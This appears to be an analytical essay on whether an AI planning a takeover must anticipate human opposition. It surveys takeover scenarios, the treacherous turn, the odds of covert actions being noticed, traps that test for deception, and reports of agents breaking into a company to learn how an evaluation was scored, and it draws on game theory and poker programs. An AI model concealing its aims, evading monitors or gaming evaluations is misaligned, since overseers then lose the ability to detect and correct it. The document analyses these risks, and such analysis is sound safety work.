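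This may change. Anthropic (June 2026), in *When AI builds itself*, says the figure has been doubling about every four months. At that rate, it would grow from 16 hours to a working year of about 2,000 hours in roughly seven doublings, or a little over two years. However, the trend could slow, and longer tasks are harder to grade. For now, the division of labour resembles the one in the essay. OpenAI (September 2026), in *Research acceleration*, says its AI systems can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still set the priorities.

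A short-term goal has turned out to be a weaker safeguard than the essay suggests. OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation in July 2026, and METR's investigators thought the agents' main aim was to find out how the evaluation's scorer worked.

Barak and Edelman's evidence about human leaders was always weak, though it is not out of date. In the Swedish army's entrance tests, chief executives of firms with at least 250 employees scored on average about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 1.2 for doctors, although the executives earned three times as much. Barak and Edelman infer that raw cognitive skill matters less in jobs with long horizons. But in the same data, executives' scores rise with the size of the firm, from 0.4 standard deviations above the mean at the smallest firms, which suggests that skill matters more as the job grows.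 Firms also choose leaders for several qualities, so the leaders' average on any one quality will be lower than if firms chose for that quality alone.

### How much response each kind of scenario allows

Published scenarios differ greatly in how much opposition the AI system meets, and so in how far the argument from opposition applies to them.

| Kind of scenario | What people can see in time | Response |
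|---|---|---|
| Open conflict | The attempt itself | Everyone able to resist does so |
| A company loses control of its AI | Warning signs, visible to a few insiders | Depends on those insiders |
| AI-enabled coup | Preparations, if anybody inside is left to notice | Weaker than in past coups, because fewer people can refuse |
| Gradual disempowerment | Nearly everything, spread over years | Scattered, and competition wears it down |
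| Concealment until resistance is futile | Very little | Comes too late |

Steps 1 to 4 apply fully to an open conflict between sides of similar strength, but few writers describe such a conflict. According to *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of slower scenarios, AI systems seize control rapidly in conventional accounts of catastrophe, leaving people little time to respond.

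Defenders have sometimes had time to respond and still lost. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, describes how Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men and little knowledge of the country. The Aztecs rebelled and drove him out of their capital with heavy losses, but he took it the following year. Critics objected that smallpox had wrecked Aztec society. Kokotajlo added a caveat about disease but withdrew it after reading three histories, and he notes that plague played no part in Afonso de Albuquerque's Portuguese conquests around the Indian Ocean. The objection that Cortés relied on local allies is harder to answer, since he had about 1,000 Spaniards and at least 80,000 allied warriors in the final assault. Kokotajlo considers winning allies part of the conquistadors' skill, so the case suggests that resistance may fail when the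 defenders are divided.

In *AI 2027*, a fictional month-by-month scenario starting in 2025, human response decides the outcome, but the response that matters comes from so few people that it produces little of the branching that step 3 describes. Those people are all inside one company and the US government. The company has sidelined or dismissed staff sympathetic to AI safety for fear that they would talk, and allied governments know little. The company's most capable system, Agent-4, has goals that conflict with the company's and is willing to scheme. A weaker system, Agent-3, oversees it, and Agent-4 knows how to look good to Agent-3. Officials think a rogue AI unlikely but agree to prepare an emergency shutdown for datacentres. The scenario has two endings, one in which the company discovers what Agent-4 is like and shuts it down, and another in which the company presses on and humanity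 loses.

In AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), two competitors are only a month behind the leading company, so a system that sought control would have to contend with rival AI systems as well as people.

*AI-Enabled Coups* concerns takeovers by people, at least at first. Davidson and colleagues describe three dangers: AI workforces loyal only to the head of an institution, AI systems with secret loyalties, and a small group with sole access to the most powerful systems. A coup today can fail because soldiers won't fire or officials won't cooperate. Replacing these people with AI removes opponents who could respond to the plan before it begins, so the plotters have fewer countermoves to anticipate. Strikes would also be less effective, since AI workers could replace the strikers. Several of the proposed remedies would restore responsive opposition,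 including buying military AI from more than one supplier and letting nobody direct enough of it to stage a coup. Davidson and colleagues also warn that if the plotters' AI systems were secretly misaligned, the systems could later take power for themselves.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a loss of control that nobody plans. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they need people's work. Wages, which have made up about 60 per cent of US output for over a century, give people money to spend and make governments depend on people for taxes. If AI does the work better and more cheaply, that dependence disappears, and people may lose their influence even if no AI system ever seeks power. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) likewise classes gradual loss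 of control as unintentional and spread over many agents, with no single defining event.

People could notice this and object, but Kulveit and colleagues expect that their objections might fail, because each remedy depends on an institution that is itself changing. Voters might ask the state to protect human jobs, for example, while companies that profit from AI use their growing wealth to influence both the state and public opinion. Firms that refuse to replace their staff would lose out to firms that do. *Why do we need social singularity?* observes that the gradual accounts all assume uninterrupted technological progress. That assumption is easier to accept if one already thinks public resistance will be weak.

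Gradual disempowerment is the clearest counterexample to the claim that opposition is the main source of novelty. An economy that doesn't need human labour has no precedent, and it would come about without any opponent's countermove. The argument from opposition also doesn't apply to this scenario, because nobody in it has a plan that could go wrong.

### Does hiding make anticipation unnecessary?

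Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) describes a "treacherous turn", in which an AI system cooperates while it is weak, and increasingly so as it gets smarter, because people would correct it if it behaved badly. Once it is strong enough, it acts without warning. Such a plan seems to avoid steps 2 and 3 altogether. IAI's *A rogue superintelligence could wait decades before striking* extends the idea, suggesting that a system with no natural lifespan might prefer to be patient and covert.

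Hiding, however, requires predicting what other people will notice. If a plan needs a hundred covert actions and each has a 1 per cent chance of attracting attention, the chance that somebody notices at least one is about 63 per cent. Cutting the risk to 0.1 per cent per action would reduce the total to about 10 per cent. Understanding the watchers better would therefore make a large difference, even before they made any countermove.

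The entry *Treacherous Turn* reports a related objection that the AI researcher Ben Goertzel made in 2016. He argued that a system with limited resources would find it much easier to learn human values than to fake them, because keeping lies consistent quickly becomes complicated. On this view, a deceptive system would probably make a mistake while it was still weak enough for people to correct it.

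The strength of Goertzel's objection depends on what the system has to do while it waits. An employee who plans to leave and take the firm's clients can simply do her job well until her last day, with only one secret to keep. If she starts copying files and sounding out colleagues before then, she has to know who checks the logs and which colleague gossips. Similarly, a system would need to anticipate very little if it merely cooperated, but a lot if it made secret preparations. Waiting is also risky because developers often retrain or replace their models, so a system that waited too long might lose its chance to act.

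People can also go looking for deception. In *AI 2027*, researchers set traps in which the employee who monitors the AI is supposedly on sick leave, or an activist offers to free it. They watch what it does, adjust the situation and try again. By then the systems are capable enough to guess that such traps exist, so each side is trying to predict the other even though no conflict has broken out. A system could draw on the long human record of fraud and espionage, but that record would be an unreliable guide because it consists mostly of deceptions that people discovered.

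## Does beating a responsive opponent require predicting it?

Step 4 of the argument is that success in an unprecedented situation requires anticipating countermoves. In some games it doesn't, because a player can choose a strategy that does equally well whatever the opponent does.

### A bet that needs no forecast

Suppose two people have reached the last round of betting in a poker hand, with a pot of 1. The bettor has drawn a card that is sure to win or sure to lose, with equal probability, and only he knows which. He may check, in which case the better hand takes the pot, or he may bet 1. If he bets, his opponent may fold and give him the pot, or call by putting in 1 herself, after which the better hand takes everything. He should always bet with a winner, since he gets at least the pot whether she folds or calls. He has to decide how often to bluff, which means betting with a loser.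 The table shows his average winnings per hand, counting the pot as money that belongs to neither player.

| Bettor's strategy | Opponent always folds | Opponent always calls |
|---|---|---|
| Never bluffs | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Bluffs with half his losers | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Always bets | 1.00 | 0.50 |

A player who had repeatedly seen this opponent fold would conclude that he should always bet, and he would be right as long as she kept folding. Once she noticed and started calling, his winnings would drop from 1.00 to 0.50.

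A player who bluffs with half his losing hands averages 0.75 per hand whether his opponent folds or calls. If the opponent always folds, the player wins the pot in three hands out of four. If the opponent always calls, the player wins 2 in half the hands, loses 1 in a quarter and gets nothing in the rest. Any mixture of folding and calling gives the same average, so the player doesn't need to predict what the opponent will do.

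Ferguson and Ferguson, in *The Endgame in Poker*, solve this game for any size of pot and bet. They derive the bluffing rate from what they call the indifference principle, which is to play so that the opponent does equally well with any reply. An opponent who calls risks 1 to win 2, so she breaks even if exactly a third of the bets are bluffs. Betting with every winner and half the losers produces that proportion. She can balance her play too, by calling half the time, and the bettor then averages 0.75 however often he bluffs.

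Neither player can then gain by changing strategy alone. Game theorists call such a pair of strategies an equilibrium, and each half an equilibrium strategy. In 1928 the mathematician John von Neumann proved the minimax theorem, which covers two-player games with a finite number of strategies in which one side's gain is always the other's loss (zero-sum games). If both players may choose at random, every such game has a value, like the 0.75 here, that one player can secure and the other can prevent him from exceeding.

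The bluffs have to be random. If the bettor bluffed with every second losing hand, an opponent who kept track could learn when to call. If he instead decides by tossing a coin that she can't see, he can tell her his strategy in advance without losing anything.

The same method works for a series of countermoves. Suppose the bettor holds a winner only a quarter of the time, but can make a second bet of 3 if she calls his first bet of 1. By the formulas of Ferguson and Ferguson, he should bluff with five-twelfths of his losers on the first bet and, if she calls, bet again with two-fifths of those bluffs. He then averages 0.5625 whether she folds at once, calls and then folds, or calls both times. Calculating these fractions requires considering every reply she could make, but a player who already has them needs only a way of choosing at random.

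This safety means giving up some winnings against weak opponents. Against someone who always folds, the balanced bettor earns 0.75 when he could have earned 1.00. Departing from equilibrium to profit from an opponent's particular mistakes is called exploitation, and it requires an opponent model, which is a prediction of how this opponent or people in general will act. *Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents* (2022) draws the same distinction between two aims for a learning program. One is to earn only the equilibrium value, which makes the program invulnerable. The other, more demanding aim is to exploit any opponent who can be exploited.

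An invulnerable player may also be guaranteed very little. If the bettor held a winner only one time in ten, the value of the single bet would be 0.15. An equilibrium strategy for takeover, if one existed, would likewise guarantee only the value of the planner's position. That value might be almost nothing, because people start out in control of the armies, the power stations and the off switches. To do better, the planner would need people to make mistakes and would have to know which ones to expect.

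### What the guarantee depends on

The balanced bettor must know the rules and the payoffs. If he believes he will draw a winner half the time when the true figure is a quarter, he will bluff with half his losers instead of a sixth. An opponent who knows the true figure will call every bet, and the bettor will average 0.125 instead of the 0.375 that correct play guarantees. Ferguson and Ferguson remark that in a real poker game it would be extraordinary for both players to estimate the same probability, because each must infer it from the cards showing and all the earlier betting.

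They also mention games in which one player doesn't know all the rules. In one, at a Californian casino, someone spied on the cards through a hole in the ceiling and passed the information to a player. The victims could have bluffed in perfect proportions and still lost. People resisting a takeover could likewise do things missing from the planner's model of the game, as the casinos did when they changed the blackjack deal.

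The guarantee also depends on strictly opposed interests. Two drivers who meet on a narrow road with no traffic rules both want to avoid a crash. Both keeping right is an equilibrium, and so is both keeping left. A driver who keeps right is therefore playing an equilibrium strategy, but he will crash if the other driver keeps left. He has to predict what she will do or signal to her. An AI system and its opponents would probably also share some interests, such as keeping the power grid running, so threats and bargains would matter as much as balance.

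### More than two players

This invented game has opposed interests and simple rules, but three players. Ann, Bob and Carol each secretly choose heads or tails. If one player's choice differs from the other two, each of the others pays 1 to that player. If all three choose the same, nobody pays. When everyone chooses by tossing a coin, each player averages zero and nobody can do better by changing alone, so this is an equilibrium.

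Now suppose that Ann always chooses heads and Bob always chooses tails. Carol has to match one of them, so the other wins and she pays 1 every round. Tossing a coin doesn't protect her, and neither does knowing exactly what the others will do. If she keeps tossing the coin, Ann and Bob each win an average of 0.5 per round, and either would do worse by switching alone. So this is also an equilibrium, but Carol now loses with the same strategy as before.

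Carol's best chance is to break up the partnership. She can choose heads every time, so that Ann loses 1 a round while Bob wins 2, and offer Ann half the winnings for switching to tails. Carol would then be the odd one out, collect 2 and pass 1 to Ann, who would break even. Bob could respond with an offer of his own. Carol's success now depends on guessing what Ann will accept and whether she will keep her word.

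Carol's choice between heads and tails doesn't affect her own payoff but decides which of the others wins. Poker has the same feature. Szafron, Gibson and Sturtevant (2013), in *A Parameterized Family of Equilibrium Profiles for Three-Player Kuhn Poker*, found equilibria of a small poker game in which one player can transfer winnings from a second player to a third. Billingham (2017), in *Simplified three player Kuhn poker*, found that in an even smaller game, one player can do this without changing their own profit when the pot is big enough. He notes that this could matter when the same people play repeatedly, presumably because a player could use it to reward a friend or punish an enemy.

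*Securing Equal Share* (2024) studies games with many players in which the rules treat everyone alike and the winnings and losses sum to zero. It proves that in some of these games, no strategy secures an equal share against opponents whose strategies are fixed but different from each other. In others, a player can't secure an equal share even if all the opponents must use the same strategy, because the opponents can keep changing it. If the opponents share one strategy and the player can adapt to it, the player can secure an equal share by copying it, because the rules treat everyone alike.

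If everyone on Earth united against an AI system, the contest would have two sides, and something like the minimax guarantee might apply. If many companies, governments and AI systems were acting separately, each would have to predict who would join whom, as players must in the board game Diplomacy. Cortés's tens of thousands of local allies are an example of what a newcomer can gain by doing so. Step 4 is therefore more plausible for a takeover than for two-player poker.

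### Learning without forecasts

A player who doesn't know the opponent, or even the payoffs, can still learn from results. The usual measure of success is regret, the gap between what the player earned and what the best single fixed choice would have earned over the same rounds. Suppose the opponent in the betting game folds in 70 hands out of 100 and calls in 30. Always betting would have earned 85, and never bluffing would have earned 65. The balanced bettor earned 75, which is 10 less than always betting, so his regret is 10.

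A no-regret algorithm is a method of play whose regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds. If regret grows with the square root of the number of rounds, for example, a regret of 10 after 100 rounds becomes 100 after 10,000, so the regret per round falls from 0.1 to 0.01. Such an algorithm typically keeps a running score for every option and chooses the higher-scoring ones more often, with enough randomness to avoid becoming predictable, and it does not forecast the opponent's next move.

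In a two-player zero-sum game, a player whose average regret shrinks to zero approaches the minimax guarantee, because the best fixed choice in hindsight would have earned at least the value of the game whatever the opponent did. This holds against an opponent who reacts. *Computing Equilibrium beyond Unilateral Deviation* (2026) includes a proof that a no-regret guarantee against an opponent who fixes every move in advance also holds, with high probability, against one who responds to the player's past strategies.

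When interests are not strictly opposed, low regret can be a sign of bad play. Say two petrol stations each set a high or a low price every morning for 100 days. If both charge the high price, each earns 3 that day, and if both charge the low price, each earns 1. If they differ, the one with the low price earns 5 and the other earns nothing. The rival starts high and then copies whatever you charged the day before. If you always charge the low price, you earn 5 on the first day and 1 on each of the other 99, for a total of 104. You have no regret, because on those 99 days the rival was charging the low price and a high price would have earned you nothing. But if you had always charged the high price, the rival would have too, and you would have earned 300.

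Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, argue that ordinary regret loses much of its meaning against an opponent who adapts. Let f_t(x₁, …, x_t) be the player's loss in round t, which may depend on every move so far. Then, adding up over all the rounds,

regret = Σ f_t(x₁, …, x_t) − min over y of Σ f_t(x₁, …, x_{t−1}, y)

policy regret = Σ f_t(x₁, …, x_t) − min over y of Σ f_t(y, …, y).

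The first formula compares the player with someone who plays y while the opponent keeps reacting to the player's original moves, which could never happen. Policy regret compares the player with someone who played y from the start and faced the opponent's responses to it. For the petrol station, the policy regret is 300 − 104 = 196.

Arora and colleagues then prove that low policy regret is not always achievable in bandit problems, where players see only the loss from the move they made. For any method of play, there is an opponent with unlimited memory against whom policy regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

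Their proof uses an opponent whose reaction to your first move is permanent, like a nightclub doorman who decides on your first visit whether to let you in from then on. Suppose he bars you for life if you joke with him that night. If your learning method makes you joke with probability one half, you can expect to be shut out for about 500 of the next 1,000 nights. Had you kept quiet every night, you would have got in every time. Your ordinary regret is still zero, because from the second night on every option was equally bad. If your method is always to keep quiet, the proof uses a different doorman, who bars people for keeping quiet.

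This is the strongest theoretical argument for step 4. Trial and error fails because the first attempt decides the outcome, and a takeover attempt might be similar if people discovered it and responded by deleting the system. But foresight helps against such an opponent only if the planner already knows something about him, since the doorman in the proof could object to anything. Real people are more predictable, and most resent being lied to more than being told nothing. A planner with a good general model of people could avoid many fatal first moves with opponents it had never met.

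An opponent is much easier to learn against if its response depends only on the last few moves. Arora and colleagues show that a player can then use an ordinary no-regret algorithm by repeating each choice many times, for longer than the opponent's memory lasts, and giving the algorithm only the average result. At the petrol station, ten days at the high price after a spell at the low one would earn 27, while ten days at the low price after a spell at the high one would earn 14. The algorithm would come to favour the high price without modelling the rival. The repetition makes learning slower. Ordinary regret grows as the square root of the number of rounds T, while their bound on policy regret grows as T to the power two-thirds.

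Nguyen-Tang and Arora (2024), in *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries*, extend this to games in which each move also changes the situation that both players face next. Their results depend on what the opponent is like:

| Opponent | What a learner can guarantee |
|---|---|
| Remembers everything | Nothing useful: policy regret can grow in proportion to the number of games |
| Has a short memory but keeps changing how it responds | Success only after a number of games that grows exponentially with the length of each game |
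| Has a short memory and responds by a fixed rule | Success, but perhaps only after as many games as the learner has strategies |
| Also responds similarly to similar strategies | Average policy regret that shrinks steadily towards zero |

The number of strategies in the third case can be enormous. If a game lasts ten moves, and each move offers two options in each of ten situations, a learner has 2¹⁰⁰ strategies, or about 10³⁰. In the fourth case the learner doesn't have to try them all, because the response to one strategy is a guide to the response to similar ones. People are often consistent in this way, but not always. For example, a teacher may ignore whispering for weeks and then send someone out of the room for it.

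A perfectly hostile opponent is one of the easier kinds to learn against. Nguyen-Tang and Arora note that if the opponent always makes the most damaging reply to the learner's current strategy, the task reduces to finding an equilibrium of the game, which existing algorithms can do. More recent work on games in which players see only part of the situation, such as *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026), still assumes that the opponent has limited memory and responds by a fixed rule.

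A learner may not even need a model of its surroundings. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) describes a theoretical model-free agent, one that learns which actions bring reward without learning how the world works. The agent treats other players as part of its environment. If all the players are such agents, and each one's starting assumptions give at least some weight to the truth about the environment the others create, they converge on an approximate equilibrium. The second condition is demanding for a planner facing people who may do something it has never considered.

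### Must a capable agent contain a world model?

Step 5 begins with the claim that anticipation needs a world model. The strongest formal support comes from researchers at Google DeepMind. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that any agent able to achieve a wide enough variety of goals with several stages must have learned one. The term needs care, since people apply it to many kinds of system, from video generators to learned simulators, and *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) calls its meaning surprisingly ambiguous. Richens and colleagues use it for an estimate, with limited error, of the probability that a given action in a given state leads to each possible next state. Their theorem makes these assumptions:

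- The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent always sees which one it is in.
- The probabilities never change.
- It is possible to get from any state to any other.
- The agent takes goals as instructions and follows a fixed policy without randomness. For every goal with up to n stages, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

If P is the true probability of some transition, anyone who can question the agent can then recover an estimate of P with an error of at most

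√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

If an outcome has a 50 per cent chance and the agent performs within 10 per cent of the best possible, the error is at most about 0.11 when the agent can handle goals with 51 stages, and 0.03 when it can handle goals with 501.

In the proof, a questioner offers the agent choices between two goals. Suppose a robot uses a vending machine that jams 30 per cent of the time. It can either ring the left-hand bell and then try to use the machine ten times with at most r jams, or ring the right-hand bell and then try to use it ten times with more than r jams. The left-hand option succeeds with probability 0.38 if r is 2 and 0.65 if r is 3, so a competent robot rings the right-hand bell for r up to 2 and the left-hand bell from 3 upwards. The switch shows that the median number of jams in ten uses is three, so the questioner can infer from the robot's choices alone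 that the machine jams about 30 per cent of the time.

Richens and colleagues tested the method on agents trained in an artificial environment with 20 states and 5 actions. All the agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's last assumption. The method still recovered the probabilities with a small average error, and the error shrank as the agents learned to reach longer goals.

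Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removed two of the assumptions, extending the result to agents that choose at random and agents that see only part of their situation. He also showed that goals offering just two alternatives are enough. But he observes that in the partly observed case, an agent could achieve the goals in his proof by moving almost at random after its first choice. That choice requires calculating with the right probabilities but no skill at navigation, and he thinks that penalising slow agents might make the result false. The theorem therefore tests knowledge of how the world behaves far more than it tests planning.

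The theorem supports step 5's requirement for a world model but not for explicit simulation. Richens and colleagues state that they prove only that the agent's policy encodes a model, which leaves open whether the agent plans with it.

Step 6 becomes partly a question about competence, because language models that achieve many multi-stage goals as reliably as the theorem requires must have world models, whatever their designers intended. Marcus could reply that he meant a model that programmers can inspect, which the theorem doesn't provide. METR's finding that a language model could complete tasks of 16 hours or more half the time is only suggestive, because nobody has tested such models on the full range of goals that the proof uses.

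The theorem doesn't cover every agent. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent concerned only with the immediate result of its next action need not learn the probabilities, since it only has to know which action is best. The theorem also doesn't cover an agent with a single goal, such as winning at chess, because the proof recovers the model by changing the goal. Even an agent it does cover may know almost nothing about rare events, and surprising countermoves are often rare. If a transition has a probability of one in a thousand, the bound for 51 stages and δ of 0.1 allows an error of about 0.007, so an agent could treat the event as impossible and still satisfy the bound.

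The theorem's environment also leaves out an opponent who adapts. It can include other agents only if their policies never change. According to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), fixing the policies of some agents in a multi-agent environment yields an environment with fewer agents, so a rival with a fixed policy can be treated as part of the environment. The petrol station that copies yesterday's price also fits, if the description of each state includes yesterday's price. But the number of states grows quickly with the rival's memory. If a rival remembers the last 20 days, the description has to distinguish 2²⁰, or more than a million, histories of your prices. No finite list of states with unchanging probabilities can describe a rival who remembers everything or keeps finding new ways to respond.

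The theorem also assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other. The doorman who bars people for life breaks this assumption, and so does a takeover, which is lasting by definition. The theorem therefore applies only to worlds where nobody can win or lose permanently.

Richens and colleagues cite an earlier result that is closer to the case of human opposition. In 2024 two of them proved that an agent able to adapt to a large enough range of changes in its environment must have learned a causal model, meaning a model of what causes what. They show that adapting to new environments takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one. People who change the rules to stop a planner are changing its environment, so a planner that could adapt to every such change would probably have a causal model.

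## What do poker programs show?

The balanced bettor in the last section does well without predicting anybody. Poker programs have tested that idea against professionals who spent days or weeks looking for weaknesses. Most of the matches were no-limit Texas hold'em, in which each player holds two private cards, five more are dealt face up on the table, and players can bet up to all their chips in each of four betting rounds. The heads-up version has only two players.

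Researchers report poker results in thousandths of a big blind per hand (mbb/hand). The big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that start a hand. According to *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026), a player who folded every hand of heads-up (two-player) poker would lose 750 mbb/hand, while a strong professional wins about 50.

### Learning from regret in a three-card game

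Most strong poker programs learn by a method called counterfactual regret minimisation, or CFR. The program plays both sides of many practice hands and keeps a regret score for each option at each decision. The score is the total of how much better that option would have done than the mixture of options the program was using.

Kuhn poker, which Harold Kuhn published in 1950, is small enough to follow by hand. The pack is a jack, a queen and a king. Two players each put in 1 chip and take one card. The first player can pass or bet 1 more chip. If he passes, the second player has the same choice. A player facing a bet can call or fold. If nobody folds, the higher card wins.

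Both players begin by tossing a coin for every choice. Suppose the first player holds the jack and bets. The second player folds half the time, so he wins 1, and calls the other half, so he loses 2, for an average of −0.5. Passing averages −1.25, partly because he still tosses a coin when she bets and so sometimes calls with the worst card. Tossing a coin between betting and passing averages −0.875. An option's regret is how much better it would have done than that average, so the regret is 0.375 for betting and −0.375 for passing. In the next round he chooses options in proportion to their total regrets, ignoring any below zero, so he bets every time he has the jack.

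She has been learning too. He was betting bad cards as often as good ones, so she now calls with every queen and king, and he loses 2 each time he bluffs. Passing would have lost him only 1, because he has learnt to fold the jack when she bets.

| Round | Chance that he bets the jack | Average if he bets | Average if he passes | Total regret for betting | Total regret for passing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
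| 1 | 50% | −0.5 | −1.25 | 0.375 | −0.375 |
| 2 | 100% | −2 | −1 | 0.375 | 0.625 |
| 3 | 37.5% | −2 | −1 | −0.25 | 1 |

In round 4 he stops bluffing, which is also a mistake. She should fold her queens against a player who never bluffs, and then bluffing would become profitable again. His bluffing rate keeps swinging, but its average over all the rounds settles down. In a two-player zero-sum game, the average strategy that CFR produces approaches an equilibrium.

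*AlphaExploitem* (Murgoci, Spaan and Oren, 2026) sets out the family of equilibria in Kuhn poker. The first player bluffs with the jack at any rate up to a third, bets the king three times as often and never opens by betting the queen. The second player calls a bet with the queen a third of the time. The first player loses an average of 1/18 of a chip per hand because he acts first, and the second player can't make him lose more.

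CFR therefore works through enormous numbers of an opponent's replies, move by move, but the opponent is a copy of the program, and the work is finished before the program plays anyone else. Because the program supplies both strategies, it can calculate what would have happened if one side had chosen differently.

### Searching during a hand

Heads-up no-limit hold'em has about 10¹⁶¹ decision points, far too many to visit even once. Programs shrink the game by treating similar situations as the same, such as bets of $100 and $101, or a king-high flush and a queen-high flush. Running CFR on the smaller game gives a complete but coarse strategy, which researchers call a blueprint.

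The coarseness matters when an opponent bets $150 and the blueprint covers only $100 and $200. Rounding the bet up or down gives a poor answer. *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2018) describes how Libratus, a poker program, instead recalculated the rest of the hand with the actual bet included.

Recalculating is harder in poker than in chess, where a program can look a few moves ahead and estimate how good each resulting position is. *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2019) illustrates the problem using rock-paper-scissors. If you assume your opponent will play all three options equally often, every choice is worth zero. A search program might then settle on rock every time, and an opponent who noticed would switch to paper. So the search has to allow for opponents who change their strategy in response to the plan it is considering.

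Libratus dealt with this by letting its imaginary opponent choose, for every hand she might hold, between entering the recalculated part of the game and taking what she would have earned against the blueprint. The new strategy therefore had to leave her little or nothing to gain by entering, whatever she held. Earlier programs had assumed that the opponent would play as the blueprint did.

Brown and Sandholm compared the two approaches on reduced versions of hold'em, where they could calculate how much a perfect opponent would win. In one version, the blueprint alone lost 41 mbb/hand to such an opponent. Search that assumed the opponent followed the blueprint raised the loss to 397, while Libratus's kind of search cut it to 10. In the other two versions, both kinds of search helped a great deal, and in one of them the kind that assumed blueprint play did better. Predicting the opponent can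 thus work well, but a program that relies on a wrong prediction may do worse than if it had not searched at all.

### From Claudico to Pluribus

The main matches between programs and professionals took place within five years.

| Program | Opponents | Hands | Result for the program (mbb/hand) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claudico, 2015 | Four heads-up specialists | 80,000 | Lost by about 92 |
| DeepStack, 2016 | 33 professionals, not heads-up specialists | About 44,000 | Won by about 490 |
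| Libratus, 2017 | Four heads-up specialists | 120,000 | Won by 147 |
| Pluribus, 2019 | Five professionals at a six-player table | 10,000 | Won by 48 |
| Pluribus, 2019 | One professional against five copies | 10,000 | Won by 32 |

Claudico came from the same laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University as Libratus. It usually rounded an unexpected bet to a size it had prepared for, which gave the professionals an obvious weakness to probe. The professionals finished ahead, but the university called the result a statistical tie because the margin fell just short of the usual threshold for significance.

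DeepStack, from a group led by the University of Alberta, recalculated its strategy at every decision. It used a neural network to estimate what would happen beyond the point where its calculations stopped. *DeepStack* (2017) notes that Libratus's method was similar but developed independently. DeepStack's margin is the largest in the table, but it isn't directly comparable with the others because its opponents mostly played other forms of poker.

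Libratus faced a harder test. Its four opponents specialised in heads-up play, and two of them had been on the team that beat Claudico. Over 20 days of play, they pooled their notes each night to work out where the program was weak, even though their pay gave them a reason to keep secrets from one another. Each was guaranteed $20,000, and the remaining $120,000 was split according to how much better each player did than the worst of the four.

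Libratus had the kind of weakness the four professionals were looking for, because it followed its blueprint in the first two betting rounds and still rounded unexpected bets there. Every night it selected some of the opening-round bet sizes that the professionals had used most and that were far from any size in the blueprint. It ran CFR on the branches that followed those bets and added the results to the blueprint in the morning. In effect, the professionals' search for gaps determined which ones the program filled.

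Libratus used the pooled bet sizes only to decide where to calculate, and the repairs themselves were equilibrium strategies, which would work against anyone. If it had exploited the professionals' habits instead, they could have trapped it by changing those habits. As a minor exception, some calculations assumed that opponents would keep using a particular bet size, but Libratus relied on those only against opponents who mostly did. It also varied its own bet sizes from hand to hand, so the professionals constantly had to adapt to it.

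Libratus beat each of the four players. If the hands are independent, a margin this large would arise by luck about twice in 10,000 such matches. Nobody ran a parallel match without the nightly repairs, so it is unknown how much of the margin came from them.

Pluribus, a successor to Libratus for six players, played a fixed strategy throughout, without repairs. The usual guarantee for equilibrium play doesn't hold with six players, and Brown and Sandholm aimed to beat strong humans rather than find an equilibrium. Five professionals played against it each day for 12 days, drawn from a group of 13 that included all four who had lost to Libratus. Each player kept the same alias throughout, so they could learn one another's habits and the program's.

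After adjusting the results to remove much of the luck, Brown and Sandholm found that Pluribus won 48 mbb/hand, with a standard error of 25. With a $100 big blind, that is about $5 a hand, or about $1,000 an hour by the estimate of Facebook AI, which helped develop the program. The result is less certain than that of Libratus, because it is only about two standard errors above zero. Pluribus's winnings were fairly steady over the 12 days, which the researchers take as a sign that the humans found no weakness to exploit. In Discover's *An AI Bot Just Beat Poker Pros In Six-Player Texas Hold'em*, Brown says that Pluribus wins even when professionals have time to observe its strategy and adapt. But 10,000 hands gives players little time to study an opponent, particularly if they sit out some of the days.

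In the other format, Darren Elias and Chris Ferguson each played 5,000 hands against five copies of the program. Elias lost by 40 mbb/hand. Ferguson, who with his father wrote the analysis of bluffing described in the last section, lost by 25 mbb/hand, which could have been luck. Brown and Sandholm suggest that Ferguson may have done better because he tended to fold in difficult situations he didn't recognise.

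### How much of this was search?

Brown and Sandholm also tested versions of Libratus against Baby Tartanian8, the strongest earlier program. The ranges are 95 per cent confidence intervals.

| Version of Libratus | Result (mbb/hand) |
|---|---|
| Blueprint alone | −8 ± 15 |
| Blueprint without its least likely actions | 18 ± 21 |
| Search, using only bet sizes that Baby Tartanian8 also used | 59 ± 28 |
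| Search as in the match against humans | 63 ± 28 |

Adding search turned a program that roughly matched the previous champion into one that clearly beat it. The program still depended on the blueprint for its early-round play and for the estimates that the search used as its benchmark.

The ability to answer unfamiliar bets added almost nothing here, because Baby Tartanian8 doesn't look for bets that its opponent has never considered. Human players do, and a further experiment measured how much a program could lose as a result. In a small poker game, Brown and Sandholm left one of the three possible bet sizes out of the program's blueprint. When the program rounded that bet to a size it knew, a perfect opponent could win 1,465 mbb/hand from it. When it recalculated instead, the figure dropped to 119. An omitted bet size is a modest novelty, but an opponent can choose it on purpose, and explicit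 simulation handled it well. This is evidence for step 5, at least for programs with a coarse blueprint.

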